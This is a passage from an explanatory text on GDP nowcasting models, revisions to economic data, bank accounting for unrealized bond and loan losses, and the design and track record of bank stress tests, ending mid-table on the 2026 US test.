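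growth in structures = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending

The result was −5.6%. Adding oil wells and mines, which have their own forecasts, made it −6.3%. A second model that uses only past quarterly figures gave −1.7%. GDPNow's final estimate of −5.8% gave the monthly data a weight of 87.5% and the second model 12.5%. At the end of July, when there were hardly any data for the quarter, the monthly data had a weight of only 21%.

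A dynamic factor model works differently. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, used about 200 monthly series, including employment, prices, surveys and interest rates. Many of them rise and fall together, so the model summarises them with a few common factors. With one factor, each series i in month t is

x(i,t) = μ(i) + λ(i) f(t) + ξ(i,t)

Here μ is the series' average, f is the common factor, λ is how strongly the series responds to it, and ξ is movement specific to that series. If employment, factory output and retail sales all weaken in the same month, the model lowers its estimate of f. If only retail sales weaken, it attributes most of the change to ξ. The GDP nowcast is α + βf, with α and β estimated from past quarters.

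Giannone and colleagues say the data have a "jagged edge", because some series run to the current month and others stop one or two months earlier. A reporting triangle has similar gaps. Their model gives a missing figure no weight by treating it as infinitely noisy, and it uses a Kalman filter to update the factors as figures arrive. The New York Fed's nowcast is also a dynamic factor model.

### A surprise times a weight

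A strong jobs report doesn't raise a factor nowcast if the model had already predicted it. As the New York Fed explains, only the difference between the released figure and the model's prediction matters:

change in nowcast = weight × (released figure − predicted figure)

If the model predicts 150,000 new jobs, the report shows 50,000, and the weight is 0.3 percentage points per 100,000 jobs, the nowcast falls by 0.3 points. When several reports arrive in a week, their effects add up. Revisions to old data and new estimates of the model's parameters can also move the nowcast.

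How much weight a report gets in a nowcast depends partly on when it comes out. Giannone and colleagues point out that if two series always moved together, only the one released first would affect the nowcast. In their tests, the Philadelphia Fed's manufacturing survey had a large effect because it was the first report about the current month. Industrial production, which BEA's accounts reflect more directly, added little because earlier reports had provided much of the same information.

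The same surprise can push the two designs' estimates in opposite directions. Imports rose unexpectedly in the trade report for July 2025. The New York Fed's nowcast rose slightly, because imports usually rise when the economy is strong. GDPNow subtracts imports, as BEA does, so its estimate of trade's contribution to growth fell from 0.69 to 0.24 percentage points. Higher estimates of consumption and equipment investment offset the fall, so GDPNow's overall growth estimate stayed at 3.0%.

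### Accuracy before and during a shock

According to Higgins, GDPNow's last estimate before BEA's first release differed from that release by an average of 0.49 percentage points in 2014–19 and 0.65 points from 2021 to mid-2025. For comparison, the standard deviation of quarterly GDP growth from 2000 to 2019 was 2.3 points. The Atlanta Fed reports a larger average error, 0.82 points, for 2011 to 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic. The Atlanta Fed found no compelling evidence that GDPNow was more accurate than professional forecasters.

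Early estimates are much less useful. In the first month of a quarter, the model of Giannone and colleagues did worse than assuming average growth. It became more accurate than that assumption only once it included the jobs report published early in the second month, and then it kept improving. For later quarters, neither the model nor the professional forecasters did better than assuming average growth.

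O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025) combined the two designs in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, using common factors to estimate six components of GDP and then adding them up. From 2006 to 2024, the combined model's typical error was about 15% smaller than that of the New York Fed's model. It was more accurate than GDPNow until about six weeks before BEA's first release, and less accurate after that. These comparisons leave out the first quarter of 2009 and the second and third quarters of 2020, when the economy was changing fastest, so they provide little evidence about accuracy at turning points.

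Some evidence on turning points comes from the 2001 slowdown, which the model of Giannone and colleagues tracked about as well as professional forecasters did. The pandemic was much harder to track. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the data had become so volatile, and relaunched it two years later with a redesigned model. Its economists reconstructed what the new model would have estimated for the second quarter of 2020. The first large fall in the estimate came in late April. In early May, the April jobs report pushed it to −143.1%, which is impossible even as an annual rate because output can't fall by more than 100%. The last estimate was −36.6%, compared with BEA's first figure of −32.9%.

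The model therefore detected the collapse almost three months before BEA published its estimate, but only after the recession's low point in April. Its uncertainty band was far too narrow. The final band, which should have contained the outcome 68% of the time, was 2.8 points wide, while the error was 3.7 points. The designers also had hindsight, since they included a factor that operated only from March to September 2020.

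In early 2025, companies rushed to import goods before new US tariffs took effect. The combined model subtracted these imports. Many of the goods were going into warehouses, where they would count as an increase in inventories and cancel out the subtraction, but the inventory data arrived later. On 18 April, the combined model estimated first-quarter growth at −3.16%, while the New York Fed's existing model estimated 2.58%. BEA's October 2026 figure for the quarter was 0.1%, so both models were wrong by at least 2.4 points.

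GDPNow's standard version also subtracted imports of gold bars, which had surged, although BEA excludes such gold from GDP. Its final error was the largest since 2020. A version that removed gold was more accurate but still had a sizeable error.

Models can also disagree without an obvious shock. On 5 September 2025, the St. Louis Fed's nowcast of third-quarter GDP growth was 0.57%, according to GlobeSt's *Competing Fed Bank Models Show Wide Gap in Growth Forecasts* (2025), while GDPNow's was 3.1%. BEA's first figure was 4.3%. By late November, GDPNow had risen to 3.9%, closer to BEA's figure than the forecasters' consensus of 3.2% given by CME Group (2025).

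A year later, GDPNow came even closer to BEA's first figure. Its last estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026), which was 0.1 points below BEA's first figure but 1.0 point off its second.

### Vintages

A nowcast's measured accuracy therefore depends on which vintage of the official data it is compared with. A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. The table shows three successive estimates of annualised growth for three quarters. The final column is from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*.

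| Quarter | Earlier vintage | Next vintage | October 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −0.5% | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

For the first half of 2025, the earlier vintages of the data are from just before and just after BEA's September 2025 revision. Today's data show that the economy grew slightly in the first quarter of 2025, but the figures officials had at the time showed a decline.

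Until 2001, researchers who wanted figures as originally published usually had to look them up in printed reports. That year, economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, a collection of vintages going back to 1965. It lets researchers test a forecasting method using only the figures that were available on each date. But archives are often incomplete. Giannone and colleagues had no vintages for many of their 200 series, so they reproduced the timing of past releases but used the revised figures available in March 2005. Substituting the original GDP figures didn't change their main results.

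Vintages also affect judgements about past policy. The Taylor rule, which economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, recommends an interest rate for a central bank:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 6% and a gap of zero, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 10%. If officials believe output is 6% below the sustainable level, it gives 7%.

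Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that errors in early economic estimates greatly changed the interest rates recommended by the Taylor rule. Judged on revised data, the Federal Reserve seems to have departed from the rule in the 1970s and set rates too low. With the data available at the time, the rule would have recommended rates much closer to the ones it chose. Much of the error was in estimates of how much the economy could sustainably produce. Nobody can observe that quantity, so better GDP figures alone would not have corrected the error.

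### News and noise

A large revision doesn't necessarily mean that the first estimate was badly made. If the statisticians used everything they knew, the revision reflects only information that arrived later, so nobody could have predicted its direction. Economists call this kind of revision news. If the first estimate instead equals the final figure plus a random measurement error, the revision removes that error, which economists call noise, and is partly predictable.

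Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the first estimate has a noise error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best guess at the final figure is

2 + 4/(4 + 1) × (first estimate − 2)

The fraction is the variance of true growth divided by the variance of the first estimates. When the first estimate is 5%, the best guess is therefore 4.4%, because an unusually high figure probably contains a positive error. If revisions were pure news, the best guess would remain 5%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, economists check whether past revisions were correlated with anything known when the first estimate came out.

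In the 1980s, Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro found that revisions to US output were mostly news. O'Keeffe and Petrova's results suggest there is some noise as well. They found that professional forecasts made shortly before each release were closer, on average, to the figures available in April 2025 than BEA's first estimates were. If BEA's first estimates made the best use of all available information, that could happen only by chance. But BEA's job is to measure output from source data, and replacing its measurement with a forecast would make the official figure less useful as independent evidence.

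### Nearly 900,000 missing jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates US employment from a fast survey and later corrects the figures with a near-complete count. Every month, it asks almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies how many people are on their payrolls. Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the survey misses jobs lost at firms that have closed and jobs created at new firms not yet in the sample. BLS uses a model to estimate the difference between the two, and the model can go wrong when the pattern of openings and closures changes.

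Unemployment insurance records count almost all workers but take months to compile. In late August 2026, the survey data ran to July, but the insurance data ran only to the previous December (Berger, 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*). Once a year, BLS makes a benchmark revision, adjusting the survey's employment level for March to match the insurance records.

| Month of benchmark | Change in number of jobs | Average change per month over the preceding year |
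|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −598,000 | −50,000 |
| March 2025 | −898,000 | −75,000 |
| March 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −7,000 |

The March 2025 revision changed total employment by only about 0.6% but had a large effect on estimated job growth. BLS spreads the correction fairly evenly over the previous 12 months, so a reported gain of 150,000 jobs a month would have become 75,000.

Assuming that the March 2026 revision would match the previous one, and subtracting that amount in advance, would have produced an error of about 800,000 jobs, even though several revisions in a row had been downward. Berger looked at the early insurance data and thought an upward revision more likely. This was also wrong, but by much less. BLS will publish the final March 2026 figure in February 2027.

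### The 2025 shutdown

The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 delayed the publication of economic data and also interrupted its collection. Employers keep payroll records, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could collect October's job numbers afterwards. But it did not interview households about October later, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. Most of October's consumer price data are also missing because BLS did not collect them afterwards.

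BEA normally publishes its first estimate of third-quarter GDP at the end of October. In 2025 it published a single estimate in late December instead of the first two, as Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* reported. The first estimate for the fourth quarter came out on 20 February rather than 29 January, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

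The shutdown also reduced output. investingLive (2026) reported that BEA first estimated fourth-quarter growth at 1.4%, while GDPNow's last estimate and the average forecast in a Reuters survey were both 3.0%. The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Slows in Q4, but Early Q1 Data Signals a Rebound* (2026) attributes about 0.9 points of lost growth to lower government spending. Even if the forecasts had missed this effect entirely, it would explain only a little over half of their 1.6-point error.

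## When do a bank's losses appear in its accounts?

A bank's accounts can leave out a loss for years, even when anyone could calculate it from market prices, whereas statistical offices revise GDP as better data arrive.

A bank's balance sheet lists its assets, such as loans, bonds and cash, and its liabilities, which are mostly customers' deposits. The difference is its equity, which belongs to the owners. A bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 90 has equity of 10, so its assets can lose 10 in value and it can still repay depositors in full. Equity divided by assets is the capital ratio, here 10%. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk first, but the weights mainly reflect the risk that borrowers won't repay. US government bonds have a weight of zero, even though their price can fall.

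### One bond, two values

Suppose 40 of the bank's 100 in assets is in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% interest a year, and that the bank bought them at face value. Soon afterwards, market yields rise to 4%. Nobody will now pay full price for a bond that pays 1.5%, so its price falls to the value of its future payments discounted at 4% a year:

1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 101.5/1.04¹⁰ = 79.7

Historical cost accounting values an asset at what the bank paid for it, with some adjustments. Under this method, the bonds still count as 40 and the bank reports equity of 10. Mark-to-market accounting uses the current price, so the bonds count as 31.9 and equity is 1.9. The difference of 8.1 is the unrealized loss.

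Under historical cost, the bank still bears the loss, but it is spread over ten years. If the bank keeps the bonds until they mature, it gets its 40 back, but until then it earns 0.6 a year when new bonds would pay 1.6. Missing out on 1.0 a year for ten years is worth 8.1 today, the same as the fall in the bonds' price.

Defenders of historical cost argue that the market price is irrelevant if the bank never sells. Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020) object in *Accounting for Financial Stability* that a bank with short-term funding must keep persuading its lenders to stay, which is much like repeatedly selling claims on its assets at current prices. If the lenders leave, the bank has to sell at 79.7 even if it never intended to sell. The accounting treatment depends on the bank's intentions or business model, but its funding may matter more.

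### The same bond in two categories

US banks put most of their bonds into one of two categories. Held-to-maturity bonds appear on the balance sheet at historical cost, with their market value given in the notes. Available-for-sale bonds appear at market value. Unrealized losses on them reduce equity through an item called accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI), but don't reduce profit.

Regulators can then add those losses back when they calculate the capital that counts towards a bank's legal minimum. This adjustment is a prudential filter. The international agreement known as Basel III abolished it for available-for-sale bonds, but after banks objected, US regulators let all but the largest choose whether to keep it. Ignoring tax, the bank in the example could report any of these figures:

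| Category | Bonds on balance sheet | Reported equity | Regulatory capital with filter | Regulatory capital without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held to maturity | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Available for sale | 31.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.9 |

In the third quarter of 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.44% to 5.29%. The Edge Malaysia's *BofA's bond portfolio surpasses US$100 bil in paper losses* (2026) reported that Bank of America's unrealized losses on bonds grew by 28% in three months to more than $109 billion. Losses in accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI) more than doubled at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Walker's *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3* (2026) reported that these losses reached 15% of core regulatory capital at large regional banks.

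A filter is meant to stop a temporary fall in prices from forcing banks to sell, but it can also let them put off dealing with a lasting fall. Bischof and colleagues compared banks under different filter rules and found that those with a filter were less likely to cut dividends, raise capital or reduce risk in response to losses on available-for-sale bonds.

### Incurred and expected losses on loans

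Banks usually report loans at historical cost minus an allowance, their estimate of what borrowers will fail to repay. Until recently, they could record only incurred losses. Under the US version of this rule, a bank could record a loss only if the event causing it had already happened and the loss was "probable", which accountants usually took to mean more than 50% likely.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million and a recession is approaching. It expects 6% of the loans to default and expects to lose half the money on each of those, or $3 million in total. If the borrowers are all still paying, the bank can record little or none of this expected loss under the incurred-loss rule.

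After the 2008 financial crisis, governments blamed the rule for making banks record losses late. Banks that follow international standards switched to recording expected losses in 2018, and large US banks began switching in 2020. The US bank in the example would now record the full $3 million at once. Under international rules, a bank at first counts only the losses it expects from a loan defaulting within 12 months, then counts expected losses over the loan's whole life if its risk rises significantly.

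Neither rule covers losses from higher interest rates. A 3% mortgage whose borrower never misses a payment has no credit loss, even if new mortgages pay 7% and nobody would buy the old one at face value.

### Did the rules cause the delay?

Bischof and colleagues compared the allowances of 237 US banks at the end of 2008 with estimates of future loan losses made in early 2009, mostly by analysts at financial firms. For the median bank among 15 large ones, the estimate was about three times the allowance. Across all 237 it was about five times, although for most of these banks the calculation assumed standard loss rates for each type of loan. For the median large bank, the estimate was only 9% higher than the losses the bank recorded over the next three years.

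The incurred-loss rule could explain the gap, since the analysts were predicting losses that had not yet occurred. But banks could have warned investors about expected losses without recording them. Bischof and colleagues searched the announcements of 911 financial institutions in 2007 and 2008 and found such warnings from only 23. None of the warnings came in the second half of 2008, when the recession was obvious.

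Some banks revealed more in the notes to their accounts, where they had to estimate the market value of their loans. Capital One had an allowance of $4.5 billion, but in its notes it valued the loans a further $10.1 billion below their book value. The total of $14.6 billion exceeded the analysts' estimate of $11.8 billion, so the rule may have kept Capital One from recording losses it expected. At the median large bank, however, the analysts' estimate was about a third higher than the losses implied by the allowance and notes together.

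The best evidence that banks had a choice about when to record losses comes from Europe. In 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the 2013 accounts of 130 banks and decided that 112 of them should have set aside more for bad loans. It used the same incurred-loss rules as the banks, so the rules alone don't explain the shortfalls it found. The corrections tended to be larger at banks with little capital to spare, which had the most to lose from reporting the losses. Deciding when a loss has occurred requires judgement, so a correction doesn't prove that a bank broke the rules.

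The newer rules may not solve this problem, because estimating expected losses takes even more judgement. Bischof and colleagues think stricter enforcement matters more than another change to the formula.

When a property company can't repay a loan on time, the bank can also delay reporting a loss by extending the deadline instead of reporting a default. Critics call this "extend and pretend". *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that US banks had concealed losses in this way, particularly banks closer to insolvency that had lenient state supervisors. After interest rates rose and more people worked from home, 44% of office loans were larger than the value of the property. The study estimated that if 10% of commercial property loans defaulted, banks would lose another $80 billion.

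Extending a loan can be sensible if the borrower only needs time, but it makes default figures harder to interpret. In late 2024, 4.99% of the largest US banks' loans on rented-out commercial property were at least 30 days overdue or had stopped accruing interest, according to the FDIC. By early 2026, the share had fallen to 3.40%. Borrowers may have recovered, or banks may have written off bad loans or given borrowers more time.

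### Marking every bank to market

Outsiders can estimate the unrealized losses without waiting for banks to report them. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, did this for all US banks after the Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from 0.08% to 4.57% in a year. The banks' regulatory filings show how much they hold in loans and bonds of different maturities. The economists multiplied each amount by the fall in the price of government bonds of similar maturity and added up the results:

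loss = sum over maturities of price fall × (m × mortgages + other loans and bonds)

Here "mortgages" includes bonds backed by mortgages. Mortgages respond differently to interest rates than government bonds do, partly because homeowners can repay early. The factor m adjusts for this difference. It is the fall in the price of a mortgage-bond fund divided by the fall in a government-bond index. Government bonds with 10 to 20 years left lost about 25% of their value, so a bank with $20 million of business loans in that range would have lost about $5 million on them, even if every borrower was paying on time.

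By March 2023, the assets of US banks were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed. The average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value, and those of the worst-hit 5% of banks had lost about 20% or more. The average bank had started with equity of 10% of its assets, so a 10% loss would have left it with almost no equity at market prices. More than 500 banks had larger losses relative to their size than Silicon Valley Bank, which suffered a run that month after disclosing losses on its bonds.

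The total loss depends heavily on how long the loans last. Jiang and colleagues used the maturities in the loan contracts, but many borrowers repay early, and a shorter loan loses less value when rates rise. When they instead used prices from mortgage bond trades, which reflect early repayment, the loss was smaller but still more than $1 trillion. They cite two other research teams, whose estimates were $1.1 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The lower estimate is based on prices from the end of 2022 and shorter assumed maturities for some loans.

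A rough check supports the higher figure. Sixty-two banks had published the duration of their assets, which measures how sensitive the assets' value is to interest rates, and the average was 4.6 years. A rise of one percentage point in rates would therefore cut the assets' value by about 4.6%, and a rise of two points would cut it by about 9.2%. US banks held $24 trillion of assets, so the loss would again be about $2.2 trillion. But banks that choose to publish their duration may not be typical.

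Banks could have offset the losses with interest-rate swaps, contracts that can pay out when rates rise, but these hedged only about 6% of US bank assets. The loss estimates differ by a factor of two, but even the lowest equals about half of the banks' total equity before rates rose.

### Why the official figure is smaller

The official total was $486 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $326.7 billion three months earlier but below the $684 billion of the third quarter of 2023, EconoTimes reports. Even the 2023 figure was less than a third of the $2.2 trillion estimate for March of that year.

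The official figure for banks' unrealized losses covers only held-to-maturity and available-for-sale securities. It leaves out loans, although banks hold more than $13 trillion of them. Scaling up the 2023 estimate would not give the losses on loans, because banks have since made many new loans at higher rates. Long-term loans and securities also fell from 39.7% of banks' assets in late 2022 to 33.0% in early 2026, according to the FDIC.

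Much of the official total doesn't reduce reported equity either. The FDIC put losses on held-to-maturity securities at $207.4 billion at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the total.

Unrealized losses can grow while banks report healthy profits. In the third quarter of 2026, unrealized losses on securities rose by about $159 billion even though US banks reported a combined profit of $84.8 billion, according to Haberler's *ABD'de bankaların net kârı 2026'nın üçüncü çeyreğinde 84,8 milyar dolara geriledi* (2026).

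### Can market prices be too low?

In 2008, the economists Franklin Allen and Elena Carletti argued that market prices can be a poor guide to value in a crisis, because they may depend on how much cash buyers have rather than on what an asset will eventually pay.

Suppose interest rates haven't changed and the bonds in the example are still worth their full price to anyone who can wait. Another bank urgently needs cash and sells the same kind of bond for 85. Under mark-to-market accounting, the first bank must also value its bonds at 85, which cuts its equity from 10 to 4. If regulators require 5, it may have to sell bonds too. Those sales would lower the price further and spread the problem to other banks.

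Guillaume Plantin, Haresh Sapra and Hyun Song Shin showed, also in 2008, that the fear of such a fall can make banks sell before others do. The damage is worst for long-lived assets that rarely trade, such as most bank loans. They also found that historical cost causes bad sales too, because a bank can report a gain only by selling assets whose price has risen.

Christian Laux and Christian Leuz replied in 2009 and 2010 that mark-to-market accounting had probably done little to cause the 2008 crisis. Banks reported most of their loans at historical cost, they could use their own models to value assets when markets were barely functioning, and filters protected some of their regulatory capital. If anything, banks had overvalued their assets. Bischof and colleagues add that some of the first banks to fail, including Britain's Northern Rock, reported most of their assets at historical cost.

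The later study also looked at whether admitting to bad assets set off panics. The 20 large US and European banks it covered disclosed their bad assets late and often had to revise the figures upward, but there was little sign that the disclosures destabilised them. Investors were already worried by then. Earlier disclosures might have caused a stronger reaction because they would have been more of a surprise.

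The objection about forced sales is strongest for assets such as the risky mortgage bonds of 2008, which few people wanted to buy. It is much weaker against the estimates for 2023, because Jiang and colleagues used the prices of government bonds and large mortgage-bond funds. People trade these in huge amounts, and their prices had fallen mainly because interest rates had risen. In the first example, the bond's price of 79.7 is what its payments are worth when other bonds pay 4%.

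### Can cheap deposits make up for the losses?

Valuing only a bank's assets at market prices can make the bank look weaker than it is. Many customers keep money in accounts that pay less than the market rate, and the gap tends to widen when rates rise. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl argued in 2021 that the value of this cheap funding, called the deposit franchise, protects banks against losses on long-term assets.

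Suppose the bank in the example paid depositors the full market rate of 1.5%, but pays one percentage point less than the market rate after rates rise. On deposits of 90, that saves 0.9 a year. If the customers stay for ten years and the market rate is 4%, the savings are worth 7.3 today, nearly as much as the 8.1 lost on the bonds. The table also shows what happens if the market rate rises to 6%.

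| | Market rate of 4% | Market rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Equity with bonds at market value | 1.9 | −3.2 |
| Value of cheap deposits if everyone stays | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Bank's value if everyone stays | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Bank's value if 60% of deposits leave | 4.8 | −0.6 |

At 4%, the bank survives whether depositors stay or leave, but at 6% it is solvent only while most of them stay. An uninsured depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, and the bank fails because enough people expected it to. This can happen even if the bank can sell every bond immediately at the market price.

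Jiang and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling solvency run. They reply to Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl that cheap deposits protect a bank only while depositors stay, so the protection can vanish when the bank needs it most. A bank's true solvency therefore depends on what its depositors will do as well as on what its assets are worth. Insured depositors have little reason to leave, and before rates rose, uninsured deposits funded on average only 23% of a US bank's assets.

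The model identifies banks where a run is possible, but it can't give the probability of one. By early 2024, only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues considered at higher risk had failed. Government support after the first failures may have prevented more runs, and many depositors may simply have left their money where it was.

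## What does a bank stress test reveal, and when does it fail?

Supervisors use a stress test to estimate how much a bank would lose if conditions became much worse, and to judge whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. Marking the bank's assets to market instead estimates what it has already lost.

### From a scenario to a capital ratio

Supervisors first collect detailed data on what each bank owns and earns. They then write a scenario, the same for every bank, with paths for unemployment, property prices, interest rates and other variables over the next two or three years. Models turn the scenario into losses and revenue. For loans, the basic calculation is

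loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of the defaulted money lost

If a bank has lent $1 billion to office owners, and the scenario implies that 10% of that amount defaults and the bank loses 40% of the defaulted amount, the loss is $40 million.

Supervisors add the projected revenue to the bank's starting capital, subtract the losses and divide the result by its risk-weighted assets. The bank below starts with capital of 10 per 100 of risk-weighted assets, which stay constant.

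| | Revenue | Losses | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10% |
| Year 1 | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| Year 2 | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| Year 3 | 3 | 1 | 8% |

By the end of the second year, the bank has earned 3 and lost 7, so its ratio is 6%. Supervisors compare this lowest ratio with the minimum, which is 4.5% in the United States, so the bank passes. They don't use the final 8%, because a bank that runs out of capital in the second year will fail before it can earn it back in the third.

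The result depends as much on the starting capital as on the scenario. Supervisors can check the starting capital with an asset quality review, in which accountants and property valuers examine a sample of the bank's loans. Suppose they find that the bank has already lost 2 on loans that its accounts still treat as sound. Its true starting capital is then 8, and the same scenario takes it down to 4%, below the minimum. Without a review, a stress test can pass a bank that is already in trouble. The review measures the bank's present loss, while the scenario measures its fragility, or how much more it would lose under stress.

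Most tests also leave out some ways a bank can fail. They usually count losses only on loans that borrowers wouldn't repay, so a fall in the market value of a sound mortgage doesn't affect the result. A test of capital doesn't show whether depositors would run. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the US test ignores contagion, the extra losses banks would cause each other if several were in trouble at once. He therefore wants the other assumptions to be pessimistic.

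### The 2009 test in the United States

At the end of 2008, all the largest US banks met their legal capital requirements, but investors didn't believe they were safe. In February 2009, the government announced that supervisors would test the 19 biggest, which held about two-thirds of US bank assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by another 22%, and unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next.

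The banks first estimated their own losses, and supervisors then challenged and adjusted those estimates. Ordinary bank examinations cover one bank at a time, but here supervisors had 19 sets of estimates for the same scenario. If one bank expected to lose far less than the others on similar mortgages, supervisors could demand an explanation.

On 7 May, supervisors published the results for each bank. Together the banks would lose $599 billion in 2009 and 2010. Ross, Rhee and Metrick report in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises* that the banks had $835 billion of capital, broadly defined, and would also earn revenue. But ten of the banks had too little common equity, the part of capital that absorbs losses first, and had to add a total of $75 billion within six months.

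The government had also arranged a backstop, meaning money or powers ready in advance to deal with what a test reveals. Any bank that couldn't raise the capital privately could get it from the Treasury through a new Capital Assistance Program, but no bank used it. Nine of the ten raised the money privately by the deadline (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got government money through a different scheme.

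The backstop may still have mattered a great deal. An investor considering new shares in a weak bank would worry that it might fail if other investors stayed away, and the Treasury's promise removed most of that risk. The promise also gave supervisors less reason to hide bad results, since they had a way to deal with them. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, thinks the backstop played a big role in the test's success. But Ross and colleagues raise the possibility that banks also avoided the programme because they feared its cost or stigma.

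Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used share prices to work out what investors learned from the test. They compared the banks' share returns around each of four announcements with the returns normally expected. A large difference suggests that the announcement contained news.

In late February, the Treasury published the terms of its programme and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the test would not lead to nationalisations. Shares then rose unusually fast at the banks that later turned out to be short of capital, but not at the others. The results were still more than two months away, so investors must have largely worked out already which banks were weak.

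When the results came out, the weak banks' shares rose again, perhaps because investors had feared larger shortfalls. But after allowing for what investors had expected, Peristiani and colleagues found that the shares of banks with larger shortfalls did worse. Investors had known which banks were short of capital but not by how much. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) concludes that banks are neither "black boxes" nor "open books".

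That conclusion rests on only 18 banks with traded shares, and the economists, who worked at the New York Fed, had to infer investors' expectations from the February price movements. Their results are good evidence that the test produced information, but they can't show how much of the recovery in confidence came from that information and how much from the Treasury's money.

### Passing shortly before a rescue

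In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Irish banks were among those that passed. That November, Ireland asked the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue because supporting its banks had become too expensive. The next year's test covered 90 banks and used a stricter definition of capital. Belgium's Dexia and Spain's Bankia passed it, and both needed major restructuring within months.

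Mild scenarios don't seem to explain why some stress tests failed. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* measured how far each scenario cut economic growth below the forecast, relative to how much growth had varied over the previous 30 years. By this measure, the American scenario was milder than the EU and Irish ones, and only Spain's two were as mild.

| Test | Cut in growth, in standard deviations | Money arranged in advance | What followed |
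|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | 1.0 | Yes | Bank shares rose by almost 20% in six months |
| EU, 2010 | 1.3 | None for the EU as a whole | Ireland needed a rescue |
| EU, 2011 | 1.5 | None for the EU as a whole | Dexia and Bankia needed restructuring |
| Ireland, 2011 | Same scenario as EU, 2011 | Yes | Confidence returned after about six months |
| Spain, June 2012 | 1.0 | No | Investors stayed sceptical |
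| Spain, September 2012 | 1.0 | Yes | Share prices became less volatile |

US unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% in the "more adverse" scenario. But supervisors had assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, more than in any two-year period from 1920 to 2008. The test was harsher than its economic scenario suggests, because the losses projected for a given recession depend on the model.

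The European tests also largely missed the main danger. In 2011, investors feared that some governments would default on bonds that banks held. The test included a fall in the price of bonds held for trading, but no default, and it left out most of the bonds that banks planned to keep. Suppose the bank in the first example also holds one government's bonds worth 20, of which only 2 are held for trading. If the bonds lose 30% of their value, the test counts a loss of 0.6, but the full loss is 6, which equals all the capital the bank had left at its lowest point.

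Ireland's central bank ran a stricter test of four banks in early 2011. It kept the European recession scenario but hired BlackRock Solutions, a financial consultancy, to forecast the banks' loan losses, and published those forecasts beside its own estimates. The banks had to keep a capital ratio of at least 10.5% if the economy did as expected and 6% under stress (the European test required 5%), and hold an extra buffer on top. The central bank also tested whether their funding was stable enough. Money from Ireland's rescue loans was available to fill any gaps.

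Even so, confidence took time to return. In September 2011, the IMF reported that Ireland was carrying out its plans to recapitalise and restructure the banks. Irish financial shares rose by almost 80% over the next six months, but they had lost about 98% of their value between early 2007 and the end of 2010.

Spain's two stress tests in 2012 are useful to compare because they used the same growth scenario. In June, consultants estimated how much capital the banks needed overall, but the government had no detailed plan for paying, and investors were unconvinced. Before the second test, euro-area governments agreed to provide the money. In that test, independent auditors and property valuers checked the banks' loans, and the consultants published results for each bank.

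The successful tests in the table had money arranged in advance and the failures did not, whereas the size of the growth shock does not separate the two groups. But these are only six tests, and Ireland and Spain introduced asset reviews at about the same time as their backstops, so we can't tell which helped more. Judging a test by six months of market prices also credits it with the effects of other events. In summer 2012, for example, the European Central Bank announced that it was prepared to buy governments' bonds, which would have calmed investors whatever the quality of Spain's test.

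### The 2026 results

The latest US test, in June 2026, covered 32 banks. The Federal Reserve projected that they would lose nearly $708 billion in a severe recession. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum, and every bank would stay above its own minimum. By the end of the nine-quarter scenario, the ratio would recover to 12.7%, so revenue and other gains would have covered nearly all the losses.

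The fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020, as Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports. Banks may have become stronger, or the test may have become easier. The scenarios differed from one year to the next, and not all in the same direction:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
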